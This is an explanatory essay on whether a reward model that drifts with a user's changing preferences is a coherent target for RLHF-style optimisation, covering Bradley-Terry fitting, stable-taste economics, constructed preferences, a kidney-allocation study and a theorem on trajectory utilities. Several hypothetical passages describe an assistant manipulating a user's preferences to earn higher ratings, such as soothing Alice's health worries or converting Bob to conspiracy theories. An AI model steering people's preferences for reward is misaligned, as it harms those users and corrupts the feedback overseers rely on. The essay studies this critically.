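# Whether a Reward Model That Drifts with User Preferences Is a Coherent Target for Optimisation

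## What is a drifting reward model, and what would make it a coherent target?

A reward model is a program that predicts how highly people would rate an AI system's possible actions. Developers build one from records of people choosing between alternatives, then train the system to act in ways the model scores highly. This procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), usually treats people's preferences as fixed. But preferences change, and a system that talks to someone every day can help change them. If the reward model changes along with the person's preferences, the system is optimising for a changing target, and researchers disagree about whether such a target is coherent.

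*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) illustrates the difficulty with a user named Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and tells it to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard all that and order her fast food. Both instructions come from Alice, and the assistant can obey only one of them.

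Suppose, in the same example, that the developers had trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. During training, it learned that soothing her worries about her health made her more satisfied than continually encouraging her to eat well. So it goes along with the fast food, and Alice ends up sincerely content. The Alice who gave the first instruction might find this outcome horrifying.

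### Reward functions, policies and reward models

A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each action or outcome, higher meaning better. A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its actions. The usual mathematical setting for the two is the Markov decision process, or MDP, which has four parts: a set $S$ of states the world can be in, a set $A$ of actions open to the system, a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ giving the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward function $R(s, a, s')$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, however the world got there. The system acts for $H$ steps, and the best policy $\pi$ is the one with the highest expected total reward:

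$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

$R$ carries no date. The same burger, ordered in the same circumstances, earns the same number in January and in March.

Nobody can write down $R$ for most of what people want from an assistant. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that a system could learn it from comparisons instead. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots or Atari games and picked the better clip in each pair. A neural network fitted its reward estimates to the choices collected so far, and the policy trained on those estimates while producing new clips to compare. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of human feedback was enough for most of the tasks.

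The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of two options, the probability that a person picks $A$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Suppose a salad scores 2 for Alice and a burger scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the formula predicts that she picks the salad 82% of the time. To fit the scores, the computer starts with recorded choices and searches for the scores that make those choices most probable. Only the difference between scores matters, so 102 and 100.5 would predict the same choices. Christiano and colleagues compared this to chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings is used to estimate who will win.

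Suppose Alice changes her mind, and in March the burger leads by 1.5 and she picks the salad 18% of the time. A developer who pools equal numbers of her January and March choices will find that the salad won half of them, so the best-fitting difference is zero. The reward model then describes Alice as indifferent between the two meals, which she wasn't in either month. The 2017 method allowed for a 10% chance that a person answered at random, but it had no term for changes in a person's preferences. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) point out in *Right Now, Wrong Then* that standard training methods therefore treat such changes as noise in the data.

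According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Bradley-Terry reward learning over different people can behave like a hidden social welfare function, an unstated rule for weighing one person's wishes against another's. Pooling one person's comparisons over time has the same effect. The model weighs Alice's January preferences against her March preferences by how many comparisons she happened to answer in each month.

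Once developers have a reward model for a chatbot, they train the chatbot to score well on it, usually with a penalty for differing too much from a trusted earlier version. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons. It has the same problem with drift, because each comparison still reflects preferences at the time it was made.

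A reward model can also go wrong when nobody's preferences change. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how a policy under training can move towards kinds of response that were rare in the comparison data, where the reward model has to extrapolate. The policy may then find responses that score highly but that people dislike. *Controllable AI* (2026) distinguishes this kind of exploitation from staleness, in which the reward model was once right but the person's preferences have since changed. Drift is a problem of staleness, though the distinction is less clear when a system can change people's preferences.

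### Two kinds of drift and two kinds of target

Preference drift is change over time in the reward function that a person's judgements express. Independent drift, as the term is used here, is the part that would happen in the same way whatever the system did. Son and colleagues mean this kind when they list the causes of drift as new information, social influence, cultural trends and changes in the population that answers the questions.

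Induced drift comes from the system's own actions, and it can be harmless or even good. The essay *on preference manipulation in reward learning processes* describes a cooking AI whose user doubts an exotic recipe but ends up loving the dish. It also describes a recommender system that shows someone only radical political content until their idea of what counts as moderate changes. Most people would welcome the first change and object to the second, but the two are hard to tell apart from the ratings because ratings go up in both cases.

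Formally, let $\theta_t$ be the person's cognitive state at time $t$, meaning everything inside them that affects how they judge an outcome. Drift is independent if the system's actions do not affect the probabilities of the states $\theta_{t+1}, \theta_{t+2}$ and so on, directly or indirectly, and induced if they do. Carroll and colleagues build this dependence into an extension of the MDP, the Dynamic Reward MDP. A log of Alice's choices would show that she switched from salads to burgers around February, but not whether the assistant contributed to the change.

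A developer who knows that preferences drift has to decide what the system should aim at. A snapshot target is the reward model learned at one date and then held fixed. A tracking target is whatever the person's reward function is at each moment. Alice's assistant refuses the burger if its target is a snapshot from January, but orders it if it has a tracking target.

Both tracking and snapshots are in use, if Carroll and colleagues read current practice correctly. Recommender systems trained on clicks resemble tracking, since each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. Learning a reward model first and optimising it afterwards resembles a snapshot, at least on one interpretation. The two can also be combined. Son and colleagues' method tracks drift up to release by giving recent comparisons more weight than old ones to estimate the current reward function, but the chatbot no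 longer changes after release.

### The claim that a moving target is still a target

The claim at issue is that drift leaves reward functions intact as things to optimise. A target may move and still be a target.

The strongest case for calling a drifting reward model a coherent target is that Alice's preferences on any given day assign scores to the available meals, and an optimiser needs only scores. January's scores are no less definite if they will be different in March. The instruction "do what Alice wants at the time" also stays constant, just as "buy whichever apples are cheapest" does even though it picks out different apples from week to week. A defender can go further and argue that a snapshot is the strange choice, because it ties a person to the day somebody happened to collect the data and goes out of date. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reports that for some participants the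 error of a trained model grew with time in three of four settings.

Several ordinary practices depend on something like this claim. One is periodic retraining, in which developers collect new comparisons and fit the reward model again. This replaces a smoothly changing target with a series of snapshots, and it assumes that the latest snapshot is the right one to optimise. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, classes RLHF with a retrained reward model as "reward replacement". Theorems in reinforcement learning show that adding certain bonuses to a task's reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but replacing the reward model carries no such guarantee unless some explicit construction ties the new model to the old one.

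Online feedback, where people keep rating the system while it learns, is as old as the method. Christiano and colleagues trained each policy on the current predicted reward and warned that this reward "may be non-stationary". They therefore chose learning algorithms that tolerate a changing reward, and in one of these they adjusted the setting that controls exploration. This worked, which is evidence that a policy can improve while its reward changes, but the evidence is limited. Their contractors were working from short, fixed task descriptions, so the reward presumably changed because the network was getting better at predicting their judgments. That is an easier target than a reward that changes because people's preferences do.

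Personalisation goes furthest, since it fits the target to one user and keeps adjusting it. Silver and Sutton (2025) explicitly defend such a target in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, where they propose agents that learn alongside a user over months or years. The user states a goal such as "improve my fitness", and a neural network turns signals like heart rate, sleep and steps taken into a reward. The network is fine-tuned on the user's reports of satisfaction, so the reward function "can then adapt over time". Silver and Sutton count this as a safety benefit because signs of human concern can lead to a bad reward function being corrected before it does great damage, though they grant that this does not guarantee perfect alignment.

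In a footnote, Silver and Sutton suggest that the user's feedback can be regarded as a single reward function that forms the agent's overall objective, while the adjustable mixture of heart rate and sleep is only a means of earning good feedback. The mixture can then drift while the goal stays fixed, which answers the objection that an agent with a changing reward has no goal. But this makes the goal "good feedback from the user", and Silver and Sutton treat feedback as an assessment of what the agent did. They do not consider the case where feedback improves because the agent has changed the user, as later happens with Alice.

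### Four tests of coherence

People who ask whether such a target is coherent may be asking any of four questions. Each question needs its own answer, because an objective can be coherent in one sense but not in another.

An objective passes the definition test if it gives every complete history a single score, so that any two histories can be compared. A complete history includes every meal the assistant ordered and every change in Alice along the way. "Do what Alice wants" is too vague to provide such a score until somebody decides when Alice's judgement counts for each meal. It could be when she gives the order, when she eats the food, or when she looks back on it ten years later.

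Scores from different dates must also share a scale, which the Bradley-Terry model doesn't provide. It fixes only the differences between scores, so a developer could add 10 to every score on March Alice's list without changing any predicted choice. With one fixed reward function and a fixed number of steps, an added constant raises every policy's total equally, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. The same is true if the reward function drifts independently of what the assistant does. But suppose the assistant can influence whether Alice becomes her March self, and its objective adds up the scores of whichever Alice is present. Then only policies that bring about March Alice receive the extra 10, which can determine which policy is best. Christiano and colleagues set the constant by shifting their rewards to an average of zero, but this is a convention and carries no information about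 whether Alice is better off in January or in March.

A well-defined objective may still be impossible to learn. If somebody redrew a reward function at random every hour, it would have an exact value at every moment, but no system could learn it in time. The learning test is therefore whether a system that sees only past choices can keep its policy close to the best one for the present. That depends on how fast preferences change and how much data the system gets. The 2017 contractors made several hundred to several thousand comparisons for each task, and a person's tastes might change before she had answered that many questions. Son and colleagues assume an upper limit on how much the reward function can change over the whole period, but leave open when and how it changes.

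The consistency test concerns how the agent acts on its target. Suppose Alice's assistant closes her account with a delivery service in January, pays a fee to reopen it in March, and closes it again in May when she returns to salads. Each step was the best one under that month's reward function, but together they cost Alice money and left the account closed, as it was in January. An agent that could foresee the next change in its target might try to prevent it, which would be worse. To pass the test, an agent with a drifting target has to carry out its plans without spending effort on undoing them or on guarding against what it will do after the target changes.

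The last test, endorsement, asks whether the person has reason to want the optimum. The other three tests don't rule out the assistant that talks Alice out of her worries. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, does not specify which preferences are acceptable, and that it is unclear what alignment with a person means once that person's preferences change. It proposes holding the system to the ideal of a good assistant instead. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) keeps a reward but defines it as the person's true experienced well-being over the whole course of events, which the system can only estimate. It also limits how far the system may shift what the person prefers or believes.

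Under both proposals, the outcome is judged by a standard other than the person's ratings at the time. A determined defender of the moving target would reject any such standard and say that what Alice has reason to want at any time is whatever she wants then. If that is right, a target that accurately tracks her preferences automatically passes the endorsement test, and the assistant in the sequel did nothing wrong.

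## How much of the change in people's answers is a change in what they want?

Developers have to infer any change in Alice's reward function from her choices. Their log shows that she picked the salad in January and the burger in March, and at least four things could explain this. She may have answered carelessly, or been nearly indifferent and happened to choose differently the second time. She may have learned something, such as that the salads come from a dirty kitchen. She may have been hungry in March but not in January. Or she may have come to care less about her health.

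These causes look alike in the log but call for different responses. If the cause was error, the developers need more answers to average over. If it was the news about the kitchen, they should correct their predictions about the salad but not their account of what Alice wants from a meal. *Constructive Alignment* cites research showing that states such as hunger and arousal alter people's impatience and how they weigh risks. A good assistant should feed Alice when she is hungry, but it would be a mistake to retrain it as if she would stay hungry for months. Only a loss of interest in health clearly changes the optimisation target.

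### What repeated questions can separate

Asking the same question several times helps to tell these causes apart. If Alice has a steady 82% chance of picking the salad and is asked twice, her two answers will differ about 30% of the time (2 × 0.82 × 0.18) through random error alone.

Now let $p_1$ be her chance of picking the salad in January and $p_2$ her chance in March. If her errors are independent, a January answer and a March answer differ with probability $p_1(1-p_2) + p_2(1-p_1)$. Two answers from the same month differ with probability $2p(1-p)$. Subtracting the average of the two within-month rates from the between-month rate leaves

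$$(p_1 - p_2)^2$$

which is zero if error is the only cause. For Alice, whose chance fell from 82% to 18%, answers differ 30% of the time within a month and 70% of the time between months.

A passing state could also produce this excess, because Alice may be hungry throughout one sitting and not at the next. But hunger comes and goes, so answers a month apart should disagree about as often as answers a few days apart, whereas a lasting change that builds up gradually makes disagreement grow with the gap. Even if disagreement does grow, we can't tell from her choices alone whether Alice's beliefs or tastes changed. Somebody has to give her the missing facts and ask again, or ask for her reasons.

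### Stable tastes in changing circumstances

Some economists think we never need to assume that tastes change. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed that "tastes neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people". On their account, people combine market goods with time and skill to produce the things they value for their own sake, which Stigler and Becker call commodities. The utility function, which ranks bundles of commodities, stays fixed, while the money and time needed to produce each commodity change.

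The leading example in Stigler and Becker's "De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum" is a person who likes good music more the more she hears. Her utility is $U(M, Z)$, where $M$ is music appreciation and $Z$ is everything else. She produces appreciation from listening time $t_m$ and a stock of skill $S_m$, so that $M = M(t_m, S_m)$. Past listening adds to the stock, so an hour at a concert yields more appreciation than it once did. Because each unit of appreciation now takes less time, she consumes more of it. If her demand responds strongly enough to this change, she also spends more hours listening, and a log of those hours would look like a growing taste for music.

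With heroin, past use instead runs down the stock, so each dose yields less euphoria. If a user's demand for euphoria hardly falls as it takes more heroin to produce, their heroin use will keep rising while the euphoria they get declines, even though their tastes stay the same.

Stigler and Becker treat advertising similarly. Suppose a household gets $g$ units of some commodity from each unit of a product, and advertising raises $g$. If the product costs $p$, each unit of the commodity costs $p/g$. For a six-dollar burger, an advertisement that raises $g$ from 1 to 1.5 cuts that unit cost from six dollars to four, and the household buys more burgers.

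This supports the view that drift leaves the reward function intact. Alice may have always wanted the same mixture of pleasure, health and convenience, while a busier job made convenience harder to get. If so, her scores for meals changed even though she valued what meals do for her as much as before, and the developers' mistake was to fit a reward model to meals. The change is in her circumstances, which an MDP represents as part of the state.

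Stigler and Becker concede that their thesis of stable tastes "does not permit of direct proof" and ask readers to judge it by how much it explains. But nobody observes a stock of listening skill directly, so a theorist with enough freedom in describing such stocks could explain almost any series of choices. They would reply that costs and incomes, unlike tastes, have to obey the ordinary laws of demand. The advertising example raises a different worry, because in their model $g$ goes up when the household believes it is getting more from the product, "correctly or incorrectly". On this account, an assistant that misled Alice about burgers would not change her tastes. Stable tastes would therefore give the developers a fixed target, but the assistant's influence on Alice could still be harmful.

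### Derived and fundamental preferences

Rational choice theory keeps tastes fixed by attributing every change in preference to learning. It separates a person's fundamental preferences, which concern fully described outcomes, from her derived preferences, which concern options whose outcomes are uncertain. News about the kitchen changes Alice's derived preference for the salad but not her fundamental preference for avoiding food poisoning. Dietrich and List (2009), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, object that this leaves out changes caused by experience.

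In *Where do preferences come from?*, Dietrich and List (2010) give the example of someone who used to choose food for its richness but, after suffering from gallstones, chooses it for its healthiness. In their model, every option has a set of properties, but the person takes only some into account. These "motivationally salient" properties form the set $M$. She prefers option $x$ to option $y$ when the properties of $x$ that are in $M$ rank above those of $y$ in a fixed ordering of property combinations, which they call her weighing relation.

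Suppose a person's weighing relation ranks sweet-and-healthy first, then healthy alone, then sweet alone, then neither. She is offered a sweet, unhealthy cake and a healthy one that isn't sweet. If only sweetness is salient, she takes the sweet cake. If health is salient, with or without sweetness, she takes the healthy one. Her choice can therefore reverse even though she has learned nothing new about either cake and her weighing relation hasn't changed.

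A theorist can sometimes redescribe this as learning, but Dietrich and List doubt that this works in general. Learning by Bayes's rule requires that the person already gave some probability to every relevant outcome, so it can't explain a change caused by a consideration that had never occurred to her. Someone whose preferences change only through learning is also consistent over time, and would have no need to guard against her own later choices. But a man fighting an alcohol addiction may stay out of a bar because he predicts that the wine will tempt him once he is inside. Learning also narrows down the possibilities, so many of the changes it causes can't be undone. If Alice goes back to salads in May and to burgers again in July, new information is a strained explanation.

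Dietrich and List also point out that a theorist could call the weighing relation the person's real preference and say that only her perception of the options changes. They regard the choice between these two descriptions as partly a matter of taste, and suggest that psychology may have to settle it. So even a model designed to allow genuine changes of preference has a fixed component, the weighing relation. But Alice's comparisons between meals show only how she ranks them given whatever is salient at the time. To learn the weighing relation, a developer has to observe her in many different frames of mind and know which one she was in each time.

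### Preferences that depend on the question

Many psychologists doubt that people always have a preference before anyone asks about it, as Alice has had so far. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) reviews two decades of experiments suggesting that people often form a preference while answering. Lichtenstein and Slovic's 2006 book of the same title describes people doing this from whatever cues are available.

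The central evidence is an experiment Lichtenstein and Slovic ran in a Las Vegas casino. Gamblers chose between two bets. One gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average. Later the gamblers named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the riskier one. As Slovic explains it, people setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards too little, whereas people choosing between bets pay more attention to the odds.

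If Alice is like these gamblers, a developer who asks her to choose between meals and another who asks what she would pay for them will fit different reward functions on the same afternoon. Nothing has drifted, and if she had no preference until somebody asked, neither developer has made a mistake. This is a deeper problem than drift, because even a reward model fitted at a single moment depends on there being a preference to record.

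It is less clear how far the problem extends. Two economists, David Grether and Charles Plott, tried to discredit the reversals with an experiment designed to address thirteen possible objections, but the reversals persisted. A later experiment traced 90% of them to the method of asking and only 10% to circular preferences. Their rate fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like cinema passes instead of money. Other economists eliminated them in market experiments with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Those experiments may have uncovered preferences people already had, or trained people to form them.

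The casino bets were also designed to be nearly equal in value. Almost no wording of the question would make people prefer five dollars to five hundred. So the constructed view poses the greatest problem where the options are nearly equal or hard to compare. That matters a good deal for a choice of career or medical treatment, though perhaps not much for lunch.

According to research cited in *Constructive Alignment*, people tend to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preference was weak. Some of the drift that developers find in later comparisons may therefore come from having asked people to make the earlier ones.

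### An experiment with kidney patients

In *Moral Change or Noise?* (November 2025), researchers from Duke and Carnegie Mellon universities measured how often people reverse themselves on moral questions. They recruited 1,410 people and asked them which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Each patient's description listed eight features, including the years of life to be gained, years on the waiting list, number of child dependents and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 choices and took about 22 minutes, with an average of about 45 hours between sessions. The researchers planned five sessions per person, but only 132 people completed all five and passed the attention checks, so they analysed the 404 who had completed at least three.

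Six of the choices came up twice in every session, with the features and patients in shuffled order so that participants wouldn't recognise the repeats. In two of the six, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. The other four had balanced trade-offs, with either two or four features favouring each patient. On average, participants changed their answers 6–20% of the time, and more often when the trade-offs were balanced.

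Perhaps none of this was drift. Under Bradley-Terry, someone whose fixed scores put one patient 1.4 points ahead of another will still pick the lower-scored patient 20% of the time. The team argued that the reversals were more than random noise because they were more common when a participant found the scenario difficult, used many features or took longer to answer. But the team measured difficulty by the gap between a participant's fitted scores for the two patients, and Bradley-Terry predicts more reversals when that gap is small, even if preferences are fixed.

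The comparison between sessions is better evidence. The team fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and had the models predict 10,000 random choices. They then computed how far any two of a person's models agreed beyond chance:

$$\frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of choices on which the two models agree, and $p_{\text{exp}}$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Two models that agree on 80% of choices, where chance would give 50%, score 0.6. Models fitted to 60 noisy answers will always disagree somewhat, but constant noise would not be expected to make that disagreement grow with the time between sessions. It did grow, but the effect was small, with a rank correlation of −0.12 between agreement and elapsed time.

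People also changed in different ways. The team divided participants at the median on both measures. Of these, 147 were steady on both and 153 were unsteady on both. Another 49 gave steady answers to the repeated questions although their fitted models shifted, and 55 gave unsteady answers although their fitted models stayed steady.

People whose answers to the repeated questions stayed stable came to rely more and more on the feature they considered most important. The 55 people kept using many features with much the same weights, so their reversals seem to come from difficulty weighing hard cases. The 153 people changed their weights a great deal from one session to the next. They also answered faster than the 55, and the team suggested that they were treating each case on its own or answering more randomly.

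The narrowing to one main feature could mean that participants were tired, in which case their early answers are the ones to trust, or that they were working out what they thought, in which case the late ones are. As the team acknowledged, choices alone can't show which explanation is right, let alone which changes deserve respect. Asking people directly may not be enough either. Among those who finished all five sessions, the steadier participants described themselves as using more features than their choices suggested.

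Instability also made people harder to predict. A neural network trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 unsteady participants than for the 147 steady ones. The gap was 5 points for a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everybody's answers together. The grouping partly guarantees this result, since people who often contradict themselves are hard to predict whether or not their preferences are changing. The error for the unsteady group also mostly grew with time, which is stronger evidence of changing preferences, since constant noise would have kept the error high but level.

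Participants who completed the study finished about 201 hours, or just over eight days, after they started, and nobody took part for much more than two weeks. A slow change in values, such as one that might follow parenthood or an illness, had little chance to appear. Longer gaps between sessions also meant more practice and possibly more boredom, so elapsed time was not the only thing that varied. The participants were laypeople judging imaginary patients, and most of those recruited are missing from the analysis.

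The team could have run the test described earlier, because each repeated scenario appeared twice within a session and again days later. Comparing the reversal rates within and between sessions would have let them subtract the part due to error. *Moral Change or Noise?* reports only a combined rate, but the data are public. Until somebody does the subtraction, the study supports modest drift over a week or so, concentrated in some people, and most of the 6–20% could be error.

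### When the measuring instrument changes its answer

Alice could also answer with perfect consistency and still appear to drift, because reward models reverse their rankings too. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) defines this fault as a reward model reversing its ranking of two responses after a change of wording that leaves people's ranking the same.

To produce such cases, the researchers found the words in each response that most affected its score and had the language model GPT-4o replace them without changing the meaning, repeating this until the ranking flipped. In one example, a user says that getting drunk makes them feel better. The reward model at first scored a reply suggesting breathing exercises above one expressing happiness that the user enjoyed drinking. After GPT-4o paraphrased both, the order reversed. Because the researchers searched for these flips, their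 examples show that flips exist but are little evidence of how often ordinary rewording causes them. The researchers attribute the flips to features of the text that predict people's choices in the training data but are unreliable when the wording changes. Suppressing those features inside the reward model restored many of the correct rankings without retraining.

People are also sensitive to wording, and favour a treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. It is debatable whether the wording distorts their preference or helps to create it. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* avoids this question by defining instability using only rewordings that leave the human ranking unchanged, so a flip in the model's ranking is an error.

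If a developer retrains the reward model in March and it now scores the burger above the salad, the change may be due to the new model rather than to Alice. The developer can check this by having the old and new models score the same meals under several descriptions. If the burger's lead depends on the phrasing, the developer has no reason yet to think that what Alice wants has changed.

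## Can changing preferences be written as one fixed reward function?

Suppose the developers have ruled out error and hunger, and Alice's tastes really did change between January and March. A defender of the moving target still has a strong reply, because a reward function may depend on anything in the state of the world, including Alice's mind. The developers can write a single function $R(s, \theta, a)$ that gives the value of action $a$ when the world is in state $s$ and Alice's cognitive state is $\theta$. When her tastes change, $\theta$ changes but the function stays the same.

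### From breakfast to a change of taste

Suppose an assistant decides at eight o'clock and again at nine whether to serve Alice breakfast. She wakes up hungry, and eating makes her full. Serving breakfast scores 2 if she is hungry and 0.5 if she is full, and serving nothing scores the reverse. The best plan is to serve breakfast at eight and nothing at nine, for a total of 4. Serving it twice, or waiting until nine, earns 2.5, and never serving it earns 1. Under the best plan, Alice would accept breakfast at eight and refuse it if offered again at nine, even though the assistant's goal stayed the same.

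The same example can describe changing preferences if "hungry" becomes "January", "full" becomes "March", "breakfast" becomes "salad" and "nothing" becomes "burger". Alice now scores the salad 1.5 higher than the burger in January and the burger 1.5 higher than the salad in March. The best plan is a salad in January and a burger in March, which again totals 4. Her preferences now change with time, which alters the transition function, but the reward table stays the same. The defender asks why this change should threaten the assistant's goal if Alice becoming full does not.

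### Any scored history fits a standard decision process

The argument doesn't depend on scoring each meal by the tastes Alice has when she eats it. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version. Let ξ stand for a whole history, with every state, action and cognitive state in order, and let the trajectory utility $U(\xi)$ be any rule that gives each history a single score. Their Theorem 2 is that for every such rule there is an ordinary MDP, with one fixed reward function, that has exactly the same optimal policies. The proof builds it in three steps:

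1. Replace the state at time $t$ with the full record so far, $(s_0, \theta_0, a_0, \ldots, s_t, \theta_t)$.
2. When the system acts, add the action and the new $s$ and $\theta$ to the record, with the same probabilities as before. The next record depends only on the present record and the action, so the process is Markov.
3. Pay a reward of zero at every step except the last, and pay $U(\xi)$ there. The length of the record shows which step is the last.

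The total reward along any history is then $U(\xi)$, because every reward before the last is zero. Each policy produces the same histories with the same probabilities in both processes, so its expected total reward is the same in both. The same policies are therefore optimal in both.

The reward doesn't have to arrive in one lump at the end. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, pay for each new event $t$ after a history $h$ by the difference it makes:

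$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

Here $h \cdot t$ is the history with the new event added. When the rewards are summed, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the score of the whole history. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses the same subtraction to split any reward for a complete sequence into step-by-step rewards, provided the state identifies everything that came before.

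### How much the state has to remember

Using a full record makes learning hard. With two possible cognitive states and two possible meals, each day can go four ways, so a month of dinners has $4^{30}$ possible records, more than a billion billion. No record occurs twice within one run, so a learner has little chance to apply past experience. For this reason, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, doubt that rewards based on arbitrary histories are a reasonable target for learning.

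Much less memory is often enough. The current θ suffices when the score of a history is a sum of terms, one per step, that each depend only on the situation at that step. Scoring each meal by Alice's tastes at the time meets this condition. Scoring every meal by her January tastes also requires a record of those tastes.

If all the meals are scored by the tastes Alice has at the end, the assistant needs to track more than her present tastes. Suppose it has ordered ten burgers, which are worth 5 to January Alice and 20 to March Alice. If it can influence her final tastes, it would gain by steering them towards March Alice's. After ten salads, it would gain by steering them towards January Alice's. The best action therefore depends on past meals, even when her present tastes are the same. Instead of storing every meal, the assistant can keep two running totals, one for each set of tastes.

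A reward machine is a general tool that stores just enough of the history to make a history-based reward Markov again. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes a mining task in which the final reward is 1 if the agent collected gold earlier and 1.1 if it collected platinum, so the machine has to store which metal was collected but not the route. Carroll and colleagues leave open which trajectory utilities don't require the full history.

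### The choice that comes before the theorem

Theorem 2 starts from a given $U(\xi)$, so it provides no way to choose one. This limitation isn't visible in the breakfast example, because hungry Alice and full Alice would fill in the whole reward table the same way. If somebody asks hungry Alice at eight what she would like at nine, after she has eaten, she says "nothing", and full Alice agrees.

January Alice and March Alice would fill in the table differently. Alice's January instruction about unhealthy food was already a view about dinner in March. The entry for a burger in March is 2 if March Alice supplies it and 0.5 if January Alice does. With two meals to order, the possible plans score as follows:

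| Plan (January, then March) | Tastes at the time | January tastes throughout | March tastes throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad, burger | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Salad, salad | 2.5 | 4 | 1 |
| Burger, burger | 2.5 | 1 | 4 |
| Burger, salad | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Each column is a fixed rule for scoring histories, and each has a different best plan. Whoever filled in the function $R(s, \theta, a)$ used the first column, so they had already decided to count the user's preferences at each moment and ignore the user's opinion in January about March. The function depends on that decision, even though it seemed to follow from a full description of the situation alone.

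Even that decision doesn't settle which preferences should score a single step, because Alice may begin the step in one cognitive state and end it in another. If the assistant spends an evening soothing her worries about her health, the evening could be scored by her preferences at the start or at the end. The usual reading uses the earlier preferences, a choice Carroll and colleagues call arbitrary. *Constructive Alignment* also concludes that alignment remains underdetermined until someone specifies which of a person's evolving preferences count.

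Carroll and colleagues use two stories with identical numbers to argue that the mathematics of the problem can't settle the question. In the first, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob currently assigns a reward of 10 to each step at which the system leaves him alone and −100 to each step at which it shows him conspiracy theories. If converted, he would assign −100 to being left alone and 100 to being shown the theories. Over three steps, showing him the theories every time earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 if each step is scored by his preferences at the time, compared with 30 for leaving him alone. Scored by his original preferences, showing him the theories earns −300.

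In the second story, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she gives the nudges the same scores that Bob first gives the conspiracy theories. Once energised, she wants the nudges, even for times when she is tired. Many people will side with Bob's original preferences but with Diana's later ones. The states, actions, probabilities and scores are the same in both stories, so no general formula that uses only these can give both answers.

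The defender can reply that one change came from misinformation and the other from exercise, a difference the numbers leave out. If the history recorded such facts, a $U(\xi)$ that may depend on the whole history could treat the two changes differently. This is correct, and Carroll and colleagues concede that their argument relies partly on an incomplete description. But even with a longer record, somebody would have to decide which facts about a change of mind make it acceptable.

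A bolder defence is that Alice has one true reward function for whole histories, and that her ratings in January and March are imperfect evidence of it. Carroll and colleagues doubt that such a function exists. To find it, they think, we would need either a learning method that corrects for every bias and change in her feedback, or a way to put her in a state of mind where her feedback needs no correction. One philosopher they cite thought that a judge in this ideal state would have to be omniscient. A simpler obstacle is that Alice's choices between meals, however many we observe, don't show how much January's ranking should count in March.

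### A fixed reward for any behaviour

Critics also object that such a representation is too easy to construct. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves in one line that every policy is optimal under some reward function. In each state, the function gives 0 to any action the policy might take and −1 to every other action. The policy therefore always gets 0, the highest possible total. The paper adds that if the policy never chooses at random, it is the only optimal policy.

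If the state includes the history, the same construction also works for behaviour that depends on the entire past. An assistant that orders burgers on prime-numbered days maximises some fixed reward function, and so does one that flatters Alice until she stops complaining. So finding a fixed reward function that fits everything a drifting assistant did is no evidence that the assistant had a sensible goal.

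The objection is weaker against Theorem 2. There the developers choose $U(\xi)$ first and the behaviour follows from it, so their choice rules out most of what the assistant might do, whereas a reward function constructed afterwards to fit the behaviour rules out nothing. But the theorem holds equally for a silly utility, such as one that awards a point each time Alice changes her mind. It also assumes that every complete history already has a score, which is what the definition test requires, so it can't show that "do what Alice wants" passes that test.

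### Which goals a reward function can express

Asking whether a reward function exists is more informative when we limit what the function can depend on. The reward hypothesis, associated with the computer scientist Richard Sutton, is that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. Abel and colleagues tested a version of it for Markov rewards, which depend on the present step but not the past. They found goals that no such reward can express, such as "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is just the agent's position. No Markov reward makes the four acceptable policies (always left, always right, always up and always down) better than all the others.

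A reward function that depends only on the month and the meal can't express a preference for variety. Suppose Alice wants a salad in January and a burger in March, or the reverse. Write $J_S$ and $J_B$ for the rewards of a salad and a burger in January, and $M_S$ and $M_B$ for those in March. The two acceptable plans have total rewards $J_S + M_B$ and $J_B + M_S$, and the two unacceptable plans have $J_S + M_S$ and $J_B + M_B$. Each pair has the same sum, so the acceptable plans can't both have higher rewards than both unacceptable ones. The problem disappears if the March state includes what she ate in January, because the reward can then be 1 for a different meal and 0 for the same one.

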